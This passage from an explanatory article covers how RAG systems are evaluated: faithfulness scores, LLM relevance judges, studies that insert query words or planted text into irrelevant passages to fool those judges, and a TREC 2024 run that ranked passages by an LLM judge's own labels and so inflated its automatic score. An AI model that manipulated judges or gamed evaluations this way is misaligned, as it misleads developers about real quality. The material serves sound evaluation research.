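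The checker must have counted most of the refusals in the last row as supported, because the average was 92.0 and could not have exceeded 35.5 if every refusal had scored 0. Ragas did the opposite in Mohammadi's pilot. The checker here was different (a version of MiniCheck), and the wording of the refusals may also matter, because a checker can confirm a sentence like "The passages do not give a date" by reading the passages.

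As a remedy, Pham and colleagues rewarded only sentences that the model wrote itself, that added something to the question and that the passages supported. Across four models and five test sets, the median error rate of self-written sentences fell by 38% and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. However, because the method rewards answering, the models also refused less often when the passages did not contain the answer. Pham and colleagues note that the ordinary reward already works for applications that need verbatim quotation. A council, for example, might well prefer its system to quote the notice about Alder Bridge exactly.

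### Saying less

Short, cautious answers can score higher under either definition, because claims the model leaves out can't lower the score. Measuring what an answer omits requires a full list of what it should contain. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, obtained such lists from Formula 1 timing data, which record every pit stop, tyre change and finishing position behind a team's decision. Six models explained these decisions in three languages. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest share of supported claims, 89%, but covered only 46% of the relevant facts and came last when Santillana combined the two measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, with 82% of its claims supported and 84% of the facts covered.

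The reversal was much milder in English and Spanish. In both languages, the model with the best-supported claims came second on the combined measure, so a high faithfulness score does not always mean that a model is leaving things out.

The same incentive affects systems that correct their own answers. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, took 916 answers from RAGTruth that a trained detector had flagged. They split these into 7,926 claims, and a verifier model found 3,014 of them unsupported. Then they tried three repairs:

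- Deletion removed each of these claims.
- Replacement substituted the source fragment with the most similar wording, or deleted the claim if the fragment failed a check.
- Rewriting asked a language model to correct the claim, and fell back on replacement and then deletion.

Three LLM judges then labelled each whole answer as hallucinated or not. The first three rows give the percentage labelled hallucinated, with some figures calculated from the differences the paper reports.

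| | Original | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| Share of the text kept | 100 | 64.3 | about 75 | 80.1 |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but the measured benefit of deletion was 39 percentage points with Qwen as judge and 4 with Gemma. The absolute rates are unreliable. Human annotators had found no hallucination in 176 of the original answers, yet Qwen flagged 74% of these, Llama 78% and Gemma 98%. The ranking is more credible, though all three judges could be biased toward shorter answers, which contain fewer claims to flag.

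Deletion ranked first partly because it discarded good material. One claim was that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the prison term but not the date, and deletion removed both. The verifier was also usually wrong when it flagged a claim. Of the flagged claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to the human annotations, only 40% overlapped a marked hallucination. As a result, the repairs changed 83.5% of the answers that annotators had considered clean.

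Replacement could make an answer worse while improving its score. In a restaurant description, the verifier rejected a claim that the ambiance was "classy and casual", and the repair replaced it with a source sentence that called the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence is supported because it comes from the source, and it counted as retained content in the study's other measure, but it has nothing to do with the ambiance. Mulakkayala and colleagues point out this failure and warn against treating retained text as a sign of quality. They did not ask people which repaired answers were more useful.

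### Reading faithfulness beside other scores

These scores mostly measure what their definitions say they measure. An answer written without documents can't contradict any, and DeepEval's default score is reasonable for a developer who wants to find only contradictions. The Ragas score can also agree well with people who apply the same definition. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two people rated the faithfulness of 50 answers from three question sets. Their ratings correlated at 0.96 with each other and at 0.77 or more with Ragas, which used GPT-5.1 as its judge. The average Ragas score was 0.764, slightly higher than their averages of 0.745 and 0.701.

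Other scores also showed the problem in the biomedical test. Without passages, answer relevance fell to 0.287, and context precision and recall were both 0, so Bal and Puhan recommend reading faithfulness alongside these scores. Doing so would also have helped eyanpen, because a context relevance score should be low for a table of contents. That score would also flag the copied ferry sentence, which does not answer the haulier's question.

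DeepEval's documentation suggests another such check. It describes high answer relevance with low faithfulness as the classic sign of a model answering from memory. Under the default rule, however, faithfulness is low only if the context contradicts the answer.

A reply can include an invented fact and still get perfect scores for context precision, answer relevance and DeepEval's default faithfulness. Suppose the haulier asks when Alder Bridge reopened and what the repairs cost, and the search returns only the notice with the date. The system replies that the bridge reopened in May 2021 and that the repairs cost £2 million, a figure it invented. All three scores could be perfect because the passage is relevant, the reply addresses both parts of the question, and nothing in the notice contradicts it. Ragas faithfulness would be 0.5. Context recall would also be 0.5, but the developer would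 need a reference answer with the real cost to calculate it.

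## Experiments that add query words to irrelevant passages

Faithfulness scores don't measure retrieval quality, so developers often have an LLM judge label each passage for its relevance to the query. Several teams have tested whether judges give high labels to irrelevant passages that contain the query's words. In 2024 tests, many judges did, and GPT-4 sometimes gave the top label to random words with the query in the middle. Later experiments have produced conflicting results on how much shared words affect the labels.

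### How a judge labels a passage

The usual relevance scale runs from 0 to 3. Human assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) use it for TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems. The examples below use the haulier's question, "When did Alder Bridge reopen to lorries?"

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Perfectly relevant: devoted to the query, with the exact answer | The notice that gives the date |
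| 2 | Highly relevant: has some answer, but unclear or buried in other material | A long budget report that mentions the reopening in passing |
| 1 | Related, but does not answer the query | A page about the bridge's weight limit |
| 0 | Irrelevant | The ferry timetable |

The judge applies this scale to one passage at a time. If a developer needs a yes-or-no verdict, TREC's convention is to count 2 and 3 as relevant. A program then combines the labels of the top passages, often the first ten, into a score for the search. A common choice is NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which gives less weight to passages further down the list:

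NDCG = (sum of label / log₂(rank + 1)) / (the same sum for the best possible order)

Suppose the search returns a list of visitors' questions first, the notice with the date second and the ferry timetable third. The list of questions includes the haulier's question, word for word, but no answer. A careful assessor would label the three passages 1, 3 and 0, so NDCG = 2.89/3.63 = 0.80. If a judge gives the list of questions a 3 because it repeats the haulier's question, the numerator and denominator both become 4.89 and the score rises to 1.00, so the developer can no longer see that the search put a useless passage first.

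TREC's 2024 RAG track used LLM labels from a tool called UMBRELA, and *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments* (2024) found that human assessors were stricter than the tool. Ragas's current context relevance score also depends on a judge's ratings, so it could have the same weakness, though none of the experiments below tested it.

### Random words with a query in the middle

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024) compared nine models with NIST's assessors on 4,222 passages from TREC 2021 and 2022. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI, and each ran with three prompts. The basic prompt gave only the scale, the rationale prompt also asked for an explanation, and the utility prompt asked the model to imagine writing a report and consider how useful the passage would be.

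The human assessors judged 33% of the passages relevant. Most of the models labeled a larger share relevant, as these results for the basic prompt show.

| Judge | Passages called relevant | "Relevant" verdicts that were right | "Not relevant" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 84% | 39% | 98% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 49% | 94% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 49% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 56% | 92% |
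| GPT-4o | 32% | 69% | 84% |

A developer could therefore trust most of these judges when they rejected a passage, but three of the five accepted more irrelevant passages than relevant ones, according to NIST's labels.

Alaofi and colleagues read the wrongly accepted passages and noticed that many contained the query's words but nothing useful. Passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it rightly rejected and 74% for those it rightly accepted. *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a longer journal version, reports that wrongly accepted passages contained significantly more query words than rightly rejected ones for all nine models. But passages on the right topic tend to share words with the query anyway, so these counts cannot show that the words caused the errors.

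The team therefore made meaningless passages, for which the correct label was always 0. For each of the 53 queries from 2021, they drew 100 words at random from a collection of American English and inserted the query at a random position. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of these passages (about 14) perfectly relevant. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 16% to 40%, but even the lower end is a high error rate for meaningless text. GPT-4 made fewer errors when the query's words were scattered through the passage than when the query was inserted whole, and the other two prompts also reduced the errors. GPT-4o was the least affected of the nine models.

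Alaofi and colleagues also inserted queries into real passages that both NIST and the model had labelled irrelevant. GPT-4 raised its label for more of these than for the passages of random words, but usually only to 1. This error disappears when labels are reduced to yes or no and 1 counts as no, but the passage still earns some credit under NDCG.

### Why good agreement hid the problem

Most of the larger models agreed with NIST's assessors about as well as human assessors had agreed with one another in earlier studies on other collections. A model can reach that level of agreement and still label nonsense as relevant, because agreement is averaged over passages that real search systems returned. If 2% of those passages repeat the query without answering it, a model can misjudge all of them and lose only two percentage points of agreement.

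Choosing a prompt by its agreement with human judges can favour one that makes the model easier to fool. GPT-4 matched NIST's yes-or-no verdicts on 73% of passages with the basic prompt and 70% with the utility prompt, but random words fooled it more often with the basic prompt. Across all 27 combinations of model and prompt, those that agreed better with people tended to make fewer errors on the insertion tests, but the correlation between Cohen's kappa and average error was −0.68, which accounts for less than half of the variation.

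Alaofi and colleagues cite three earlier studies as evidence that word matches also influence human assessors. If an assessor and an LLM judge both wrongly accept a passage because it shares words with the query, their shared mistake counts as agreement.

In the journal version, most of the judges inflated the scores of word-matching search programs more than those of neural ones, though few programs were similar enough in quality for a fair comparison.

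### Shared words and shared meaning

A passage that contains the whole query shares the query's words and, loosely, its subject. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of shared words and shared subject. They took TREC passages from 2019 and 2020 that both the human assessors and the model had labelled irrelevant, and added one new sentence to the beginning of each. The judges were four small open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

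| Inserted sentence | Has the query's words | Answers the query | Labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer in different words | No | Yes | Mostly 1 or 2 from most models, rarely 3 |
| A neutral sentence that lists the query's words | Yes | No | Gemma's about as high as for the answer; Qwen's mostly still 0 |
| The query itself | Yes | No | Mostly 3 from Gemma; Mistral and Qwen fairly resistant |

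For the query "do goldfish grow", the answer in different words described "orange cyprinids" that keep increasing in size. The neutral sentence used "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping in text.

One sentence that answers the query, followed by an irrelevant passage, fits the definition of a 2, an answer buried in other material. Yu and colleagues therefore seem too harsh when they interpret the scarcity of 3s for real answers as a failure to recognize meaning without matching words. Only the labels below 2 are clearly mistakes, and "orange cyprinids" is a hard phrase for a small model. The evidence against Gemma is much stronger, because the model tended to rate a repeated question above an actual answer.

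On a scale from 0 to 3, the four models gave 45% to 67% of the original passages a higher label than the human assessors did, and only 5% to 12% a lower one. Even random errors would produce some of this imbalance, because a judge cannot underrate a passage whose correct label is 0. Irrelevant passages often received a 1 or a 2 but seldom a 3. When the models had to answer only yes or no, they overrated 19% to 45% of passages.

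Discarding low-confidence verdicts would not catch these errors with these four judges. Their average confidence, measured by the probability each model assigned to its own label, was 0.87 to 0.99 for passages they wrongly accepted and 0.90 to 0.99 for passages they rightly accepted.

Comparing passages in pairs produced a different kind of error. Yu and colleagues asked each model to pick the better of two passages, then swapped the order and asked again. The models gave contradictory answers on 24% to 45% of pairs, but when they chose the same passage both times, they were right 85% to 93% of the time. They seldom chose the worse passage both times. More often they failed to distinguish the two, including in nearly a third of the pairs that matched one of the best passages with an irrelevant one.

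The researchers also tested the effect of length by having Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten and expand passages while keeping their meaning. All four judges gave the shortened versions lower labels. Expansion tended to raise the labels of poor passages and sometimes lowered those of very good ones. The original Ragas formula for context relevance had the opposite bias and gave short contexts higher scores. But some of the shortened passages may have deserved their lower labels, because only Gemini checked that they had kept their meaning.

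### Long documents with nothing inserted

Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, found a much weaker link between shared words and false positives. They used whole Wikipedia articles from INEX, an earlier search evaluation in which human assessors had highlighted every passage that answered a query. The longest relevant article in the 2009 set has about 160,000 characters. The LLM judges saw the query, a description and a narrative explaining what the searcher wanted, and answered only whether the article was relevant. The irrelevant articles below came from the top 100 of a merged ranking of all the search results submitted to INEX.

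| Judge | Relevant articles accepted, 2009 | Relevant articles accepted, 2010 | Irrelevant articles accepted, 2009 | Irrelevant articles accepted, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 94% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61% | 72% | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 64% | 19% | 17% |

Llama judged nearly every article relevant, while the two GPT models rejected 28% to 43% of the relevant articles. Overrating is therefore common among LLM judges but not universal.

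Saha and colleagues computed a BM25 score for each irrelevant article to see whether query words explained Llama's errors. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, with extra weight for rare ones. The rank correlation between this score and the model's estimated probability of relevance was 0.26 for the 2009 collection and 0.28 for the 2010 collection. Saha and colleagues conclude that false positives are not strongly associated with query words, contrary to Alaofi and colleagues.

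The correlation probably understates the role of shared words, because search programs had already selected the articles. If almost every article mentions Alder Bridge and lorries, the number of mentions can explain little of why the judge accepts some and not others. On the 2009 collection, Llama's false positives fell from 70% in the top 100 ranks to 52% in ranks 700 to 800. That decline could come from fewer shared words, a more distant topic or both.

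To test whether judges accept documents for the right reasons, the study also asked them to copy out the relevant parts of relevant articles, a task close to the one in the original Ragas context relevance prompt. With one set of worked examples in the prompt, Llama copied more than half of the article in 81% of cases from 2009. In the same setting, 58% of the text GPT-4.1-mini copied overlapped with the human highlights, and it found 81% of the highlighted text. Precision tended to be lower where only a small part of an article was relevant. A judge can therefore label a document correctly without locating the evidence in it.

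### What might reconcile the results

Differences between models explain part of the dispute. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) placed queries before unrelated passages and before scrambled words, then had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B label the resulting texts. Neither model was easily misled into labeling them relevant.

| Study | Text | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaofi and colleagues | Random words with the query inserted | GPT-4, basic prompt | About 26% labelled 3 |
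| Tamber and Lin | Unrelated or scrambled text with the query inserted | GPT-4o | None labelled 2 or 3 |
| Tamber and Lin | The same | Llama 3.1 8B | At most 2.9% labelled 2 or 3 |
| Yu and colleagues | Irrelevant passages with the query inserted | Gemma 3 4B | Most labelled 3 |
| Saha and colleagues | Unaltered Wikipedia articles | Llama 3.1 8B | Correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with BM25 |

Shared words had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B in either of the two of these studies that tested it, yet it accepted 70% of the highly ranked irrelevant articles. A judge can therefore be far too lenient without being misled by repeated words, perhaps because it accepts any text on roughly the right topic. Saha and colleagues' result for this model does not contradict the results for GPT-4 or Gemma.

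The differences found in unaltered text are also smaller than they sound. For Llama 3 8B, an earlier model of the same size, Alaofi and colleagues found 76% of the query's words in wrongly accepted passages and 68% in rightly rejected ones. Both this difference and the correlation of 0.26 are real but moderate. The dramatic results come from inserting queries into passages, which separates words from meaning far more completely than ordinary writing does. Those experiments show what can fool a judge, but natural documents give a better idea of how often judges are fooled when nobody is trying to fool them.

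Length is a less convincing explanation. A query makes up a noticeable part of a 100-word passage and almost none of a long article, so it should have less influence in the article. But when Alaofi and colleagues lengthened their random passages to 200 and 400 words, most models showed no consistent change and GPT-4 made more errors.

The prompt may matter more, because TREC's queries are often a few words long and a judge that has only those words must guess what the searcher wanted. Saha and colleagues' judges had a full explanation. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) reports that, on TREC's 2019 queries, one way of writing out the searcher's need significantly improved a judge's agreement with human labels. The same explanation could plausibly make a judge less dependent on matching words, though agreement alone cannot establish this.

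A direct test would use the same articles throughout, with the query's words replaced by synonyms in one copy of each article and the query added to another. Gemma and Llama would each judge every copy with and without the searcher's explanation. If the labels changed only when the explanation was missing, the prompt would account for much of the disagreement. If they changed for Gemma but not for Llama under both prompts, the choice of model would account for much of it.

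### Results on newer models

Inserted queries still affect some newer models. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, added the English query to passages from TREC 2022. The share of passages that the judge overrated rose from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. Yu and colleagues had found the much smaller Qwen 3 8B fairly resistant, so size alone does not seem to make a judge resistant. However, the two tests used different passages. Vo and colleagues also found that text planted to influence a judge can raise the relevance labels it assigns, and that existing filters don't reliably prevent this.

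Other work on newer models measures how well they agree with people on unmodified passages. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive versions of several model families, including Gemini models up to version 3.5, and found no consistent improvement. With the UMBRELA prompt, GPT-4o Mini matched the human label exactly on 56% of passages from TREC 2019, and GPT-5 Mini on 36%. With a different prompt, GPT-5 Mini matched on 45% and GPT-4o Mini on 39%. A developer who upgrades the judge and keeps the old prompt may therefore get worse labels.

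In *Formalized Information Needs*, the open model gpt-oss-120b reached a kappa of 0.41 on the 2019 queries and 0.39 on the 2020 queries, higher than the 0.36 and 0.35 for GPT-4o in earlier work. Models released after 2024 still overrate passages. In *NormasTCU* (2026), judges including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 rated passages from Brazilian documents in Portuguese more generously than human assessors did. Asking the judges for a rationale did not reduce this bias on individual passages.

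None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026 with inserted queries. Those models may well resist the insertions as GPT-4o did, but neither a model's release date nor its agreement with human labels is enough to show that it will. A developer can test a particular judge and prompt in an afternoon by adding real users' questions to passages known to be irrelevant and counting how many labels rise above 0.

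## A TREC 2024 entry built to please an LLM relevance judge

A search system can exploit an LLM judge by using an LLM to decide which passages to rank first, without planting any words in them. In 2024 a team from the University of Waterloo entered such a system in TREC, the evaluation that supplied many of the passages in the keyword experiments. One of the team's entries, uwc1, came 5th when an LLM judged relevance and 28th when people did.

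### How TREC judges a search

TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, consists of several tests, called tracks. In each track, all teams get the same documents and queries. A team submits a run, which is a ranked list of documents for each query. Nobody can read every document, so NIST pools the top results from all the runs, and assessors label only those. The assessors are usually contractors with a strong background in analysis, according to NIST's *TREC Lingo*.

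The RAG track began in 2024. Its retrieval task had 301 queries from Bing's search logs and about 113.5 million web passages. Each run listed 100 passages per query, and the top 20 went into the judging pool. Assessors labelled about 332 passages for each of 27 queries in the usual way. The LLM judge UMBRELA labelled passages for all 301 queries.

UMBRELA ("UMbrela is the Bing RELevance Assessor") is an open-source copy of a method that Microsoft has used for its Bing search engine since late 2022. Its prompt gives the model (GPT-4o in the original version) a query, a passage and TREC's scale from 0 to 3. The model is told to consider what the searcher probably wants, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, and then to reply with one number.

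*UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) compared the tool's labels with NIST's for 2019 to 2023. Agreement on single passages was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 to 0.37 on the four-point scale. But the two sets of labels produced nearly the same ranking of the competing runs, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87 to 0.94.

### Kendall's tau

TREC's organizers compute NDCG for each query and average it to get a score for the run. Human labels produce one leaderboard and LLM labels another. Kendall's tau measures how far the two agree on the order:

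τ = (pairs of runs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose four runs have these scores:

| Run | NDCG, human labels | NDCG, LLM labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Of the six pairs, only A and B are in a different order on the two leaderboards, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The LLM scores are all higher, but this doesn't affect tau, which uses only the order. If a fifth run scored 0.10 on both leaderboards, tau would rise to (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80, although the wrong run would still be first on the LLM leaderboard.

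### The case for replacing human judges

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) compared the human and UMBRELA leaderboards for the 2024 track, which had 77 retrieval runs from 19 teams. On the 27 queries with ordinary human labels, tau was 0.89 for NDCG over the top 20 passages and 0.94 over the top 100. A tau of 0.89 means the two leaderboards order about one in 18 pairs of runs differently.

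Upadhyay and colleagues also tried two ways of combining people with UMBRELA, each on about 30 other queries. In both, assessors skipped the passages UMBRELA labelled 0, which cut their work by about 40%. In one, they also saw UMBRELA's label for each remaining passage. Tau between these assisted labels and UMBRELA's own was 0.89 and 0.87, no higher than with unassisted assessors. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors for comparing whole runs, and that having people check its labels brought no obvious benefit.

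They did not make the same claim for single queries, where the average tau was only 0.55. UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors, giving a 2 or 3 to about 110 passages per query, compared with their 84. For a query about what Marius changed in the Roman Empire, UMBRELA gave a 3 to a list of clues that described Marius without naming him, but the assessor gave it a 0. The assessors made mistakes too. One gave a 3 to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage when the query asked why cancer rates are higher "on the east coast".

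A lenient judge does little harm to a leaderboard if it raises every run's score about equally. The case for UMBRELA therefore holds only if no run is especially good at finding the passages the judge overrates.

### Agreement among the best runs

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, replied that the tau of 0.89 was high in large part because it included runs that were easy to tell apart. When they recalculated tau for just the runs with the best human scores, it was 0.84 for the top 60 but 0.51 for the top 20, where the two leaderboards ordered 24% of pairs differently. The run ranked first with UMBRELA's labels ranked fifth with human labels, and the run ranked first with human labels ranked sixth with UMBRELA's.

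This matters because researchers usually want to know whether a new method beats the best existing ones. Clarke and Dietz also point out that similar evidence already existed in 2023, when Faggioli and colleagues found a tau of 0.86 with the older GPT-3.5 and still advised against replacing human judges.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge. Good runs have similar scores, and 27 queries are not many for telling them apart. A second group of human assessors might also have reordered the top 20, but Upadhyay and colleagues lacked the time and money to have two people label the same queries. So the 0.51 does not show that UMBRELA was worse than another human panel would have been, though it does show that the 0.89 is little help in judging which of two good systems is better.

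### uwc1 and uwc2

Clarke also belonged to the Waterloo team. Clarke, Huo and Arabzadeh, in *Monster Ranking*, describe how they made uwc1:

1. GPT-4o wrote a short answer to each query, and the team added it to the query to make a second, longer version.
2. They ran the two versions through eight search methods, skipping one combination, which produced 15 rankings.
3. They pooled the top 20 passages from each ranking, and GPT-4o labelled every passage in the pool from 0 to 3.
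4. GPT-4o compared the passages with the highest labels in pairs, once in each order. If its two verdicts conflicted, the longer passage won.
5. The team merged the 15 rankings into one with a formula that favours passages ranked high in many lists, then re-sorted the result by GPT-4o's verdicts.

This took 12 minutes and cost about $1 per query. Step 3 used a different prompt from UMBRELA's, but the same model and nearly the same task.

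For another run, uwc2, the team had an LLM label the top 25 passages from the track's official baseline, then re-sorted them by label.

| Run | Rank with UMBRELA's labels | Rank with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Official baseline | 7th | 9th |
| uwc2 | 3rd | 4th |
| uwc1 | 5th | 28th |

The baseline improved by both measures, so an LLM's relevance labels can make a search better for people. The reason uwc1 did poorly is less clear. The published accounts do not give the human rank of the merged list before GPT-4o re-sorted it, so the re-sorting may have helped or hurt. The size of the pool is one plausible explanation. For uwc1, GPT-4o judged up to 300 passages per query, some from weak search methods, and any poor passage it overrated moved to the top. For uwc2, the LLM could only rearrange 25 passages that a good search had already chosen.

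The two accounts also differ on the purpose of uwc1. Clarke and Dietz say the team designed it to subvert the automatic evaluation. *Monster Ranking* describes the aim as finding the best possible ranking regardless of cost, partly to help evaluate cheaper systems. The team may well have had both aims, but a team that wasn't trying to game the evaluation could have submitted the same run.

### Why sorting by the judge's labels gives a perfect score

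Suppose the search for the haulier's question finds four passages, and the LLM judge again overrates the list of visitors' questions.

| Passage | Human label | LLM label |
|---|---|---|
| List of visitors' questions, with no answers | 1 | 3 |
| Notice that gives the date | 3 | 2 |
| Budget report that mentions the reopening in passing | 2 | 1 |
| Ferry timetable | 0 | 0 |

Both sets of labels contain a 3, a 2, a 1 and a 0, so the NDCG denominator, the sum for the best possible order, is 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 + 0 = 4.76 for both.

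| Order of the passages | NDCG, human labels | NDCG, LLM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original: ferry, questions, notice, budget | 2.99/4.76 = 0.63 | 3.32/4.76 = 0.70 |
| Sorted by LLM label: questions, notice, budget, ferry | 3.89/4.76 = 0.82 | 4.76/4.76 = 1.00 |
| Sorted by human label: notice, budget, questions, ferry | 4.76/4.76 = 1.00 | 4.13/4.76 = 0.87 |

The second row would score 1.00 whatever the passages contained. The formula gives the first place the most weight and each lower place less, so sorting the labels from high to low produces the largest possible sum. If the judge had given the ferry timetable a 3, sorting by the judge's labels would still have produced 1.00.

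Sorting did help the haulier, since NDCG rose by 0.19 with human labels, but LLM labels exaggerated the gain at 0.30. Changing to the best order for the haulier then lowers NDCG with LLM labels from 1.00 to 0.87, so a developer who had only those labels would reject it.

This is circular because the same labels determine both the ranking and its score. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) compares it to declaring the top ten results of BM25, the standard word-matching formula, to be the relevant ones. BM25 would then have perfect precision in its top ten, but no researcher would accept that as evidence.

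### Re-ranking every run

Clarke and Dietz simulated every team using UMBRELA in its system. They re-sorted each run by the labels UMBRELA had produced for the track, keeping the original order for ties. Then they scored the new runs with UMBRELA's labels and with human labels.

With human labels, the re-sorted runs consistently scored higher than the originals. But the two leaderboards now agreed less:

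| Runs compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, re-ranked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | Not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | Not reported | −0.40 |

Twelve of the re-ranked runs had an NDCG above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. Even with UMBRELA's labels, a re-ranked run could score below 1.00 because the best possible order can include passages that the run never found. A researcher who saw only the automatic scores would conclude that these systems had almost no room to improve.

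The inflated scores are stronger evidence than the tau of −0.40. Five runs make only ten pairs, and the leaderboards ordered seven of them differently, so a few small changes in score could have made tau positive. Among the top 20, the drop in tau from 0.51 to 0.44 amounts to about seven more pairs ordered differently out of 190, so most of the disagreement near the top was there before the re-ranking. Sorting every run by the same labels also makes the runs more alike, and therefore harder for any judge to rank.

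Dietz and colleagues present the same simulation and conclude that developers should be encouraged to re-rank with an LLM judge, because it improves results for people, but should not then evaluate the system with the same judge or a closely related one. One of the colleagues, Nick Craswell of Microsoft, had also co-written both of the 2024 papers in favour of UMBRELA. The group recommends keeping some human labels, using several judges and hiding the judge's model and prompt from the teams. Secrecy is no longer possible for the 2024 test, because the labels for all 301 queries are public, as the organizers announced in TREC RAG's *TREC 2024 RAG UMBRELA Qrels Released*. Anyone who reuses those queries could sort passages by the published labels without running a judge.

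Dietz and colleagues also describe a case where a purely automatic first test seems reasonable. The design company Canva has an LLM invent a document and a query a user might type to find it again, so the right answer is known from the start. The search system contained no LLM, and changes that pass the test still go through experiments with real users.

A RAG developer can run into circularity on a much smaller scale. If a model removes the passages it considers irrelevant and then scores the context relevance of the rest, the score will largely repeat its filtering decisions. A different judge, or a few dozen human labels, would better show whether the filter helped.

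### UMBRELA with other models

In *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) ran UMBRELA's prompt on four other models. The results below are for TREC's 2023 passages, and the GPT-4o figures come from the original paper.

| Model | Kappa with human labels, four-point scale | Tau between leaderboards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.308 | 0.911 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.262 | 0.929 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.233 | 0.946 |
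| Llama 3 8B | 0.187 | 0.931 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.062 | 0.868 |

FLAN-T5-large has only 783 million parameters, and its labels agreed with people's barely more often than chance. Yet its leaderboard matched the human one almost as closely as GPT-4o's did. A high tau over a whole leaderboard is thus easy to reach, at least when the runs differ widely in quality, and is weak evidence that a judge can recognize relevant passages. FLAN-T5-large did less well on the 2020 data, where its tau was 0.717 compared with GPT-4o's 0.943.

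A cheap judge may be enough for a developer who only wants to separate clearly good search methods from clearly bad ones, provided that none of the methods uses a similar judge.

*Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger collection. It compared 42 sets of LLM labels, produced by eight teams and the organizers, for the same 25 queries. Many of the judges ranked the runs consistently but differed in how generous their labels were. NDCG scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even when the judges put the runs in the same order.

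### Relevance judging at TREC in 2025 and 2026

TREC kept using human assessors after 2024. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe a harder test with 105 requests of several sentences each. NIST's assessors labelled passages for 22 of them. The labels used a new scale from 0 to 4, based on how many parts of the request a passage covered, and people had checked the list of parts. The organizers also collected labels from several LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and combined them by majority vote, according to NIST's *ensemble_umbrela1* (2025). The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) reports that human assessors reviewed all the pooled documents in RAGTIME, a sister track on writing reports from documents in several languages.

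The RAG track published both leaderboards, and they agreed much better near the top than in 2024. The same two runs came first and second on both. For the 20 runs with the best human scores, the published NDCG figures give a tau of about 0.81, compared with the 0.51 that Clarke and Dietz found. This supports using LLM judges but does not settle the dispute, because several of the 20 runs were variants from the same team, the judges had the checked list of parts, and the comparison does not test a run built around the judges' own labels. Agreement on single passages also remained low. In a separate task where teams submitted their own relevance labels, the best entries' agreement with the assessors was only 0.30 to 0.34.

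In 2026 the RAG track used UMBRELA's labels for some of its official scores. Irankhah, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, report that a document counted as relevant if its UMBRELA grade was 2 or higher. Their system used the UMBRELA prompt with two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-14B, and submitted the documents that either model graded 2 or higher.

Clarke and Dietz had warned about this overlap between system and judge, but it did not produce a near-perfect score. Only 45.5% of the submitted documents counted as relevant. Judges with the same prompt can differ greatly. On an earlier set of documents, Ministral gave a grade of 2 or higher to 76%, while GPT-5.5 did so for 49%. A shared prompt therefore seems to matter less than a shared model or, as in the simulation, shared labels.

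The team's tests before the competition look more circular. Irankhah and colleagues tuned the system on 22 requests from 2025, using labels from three LLMs, two of which were also part of the system.

| Judge | Used to grade documents in the system | NDCG, top 10 | After re-ranking by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | Yes | 0.712 | 0.722 |
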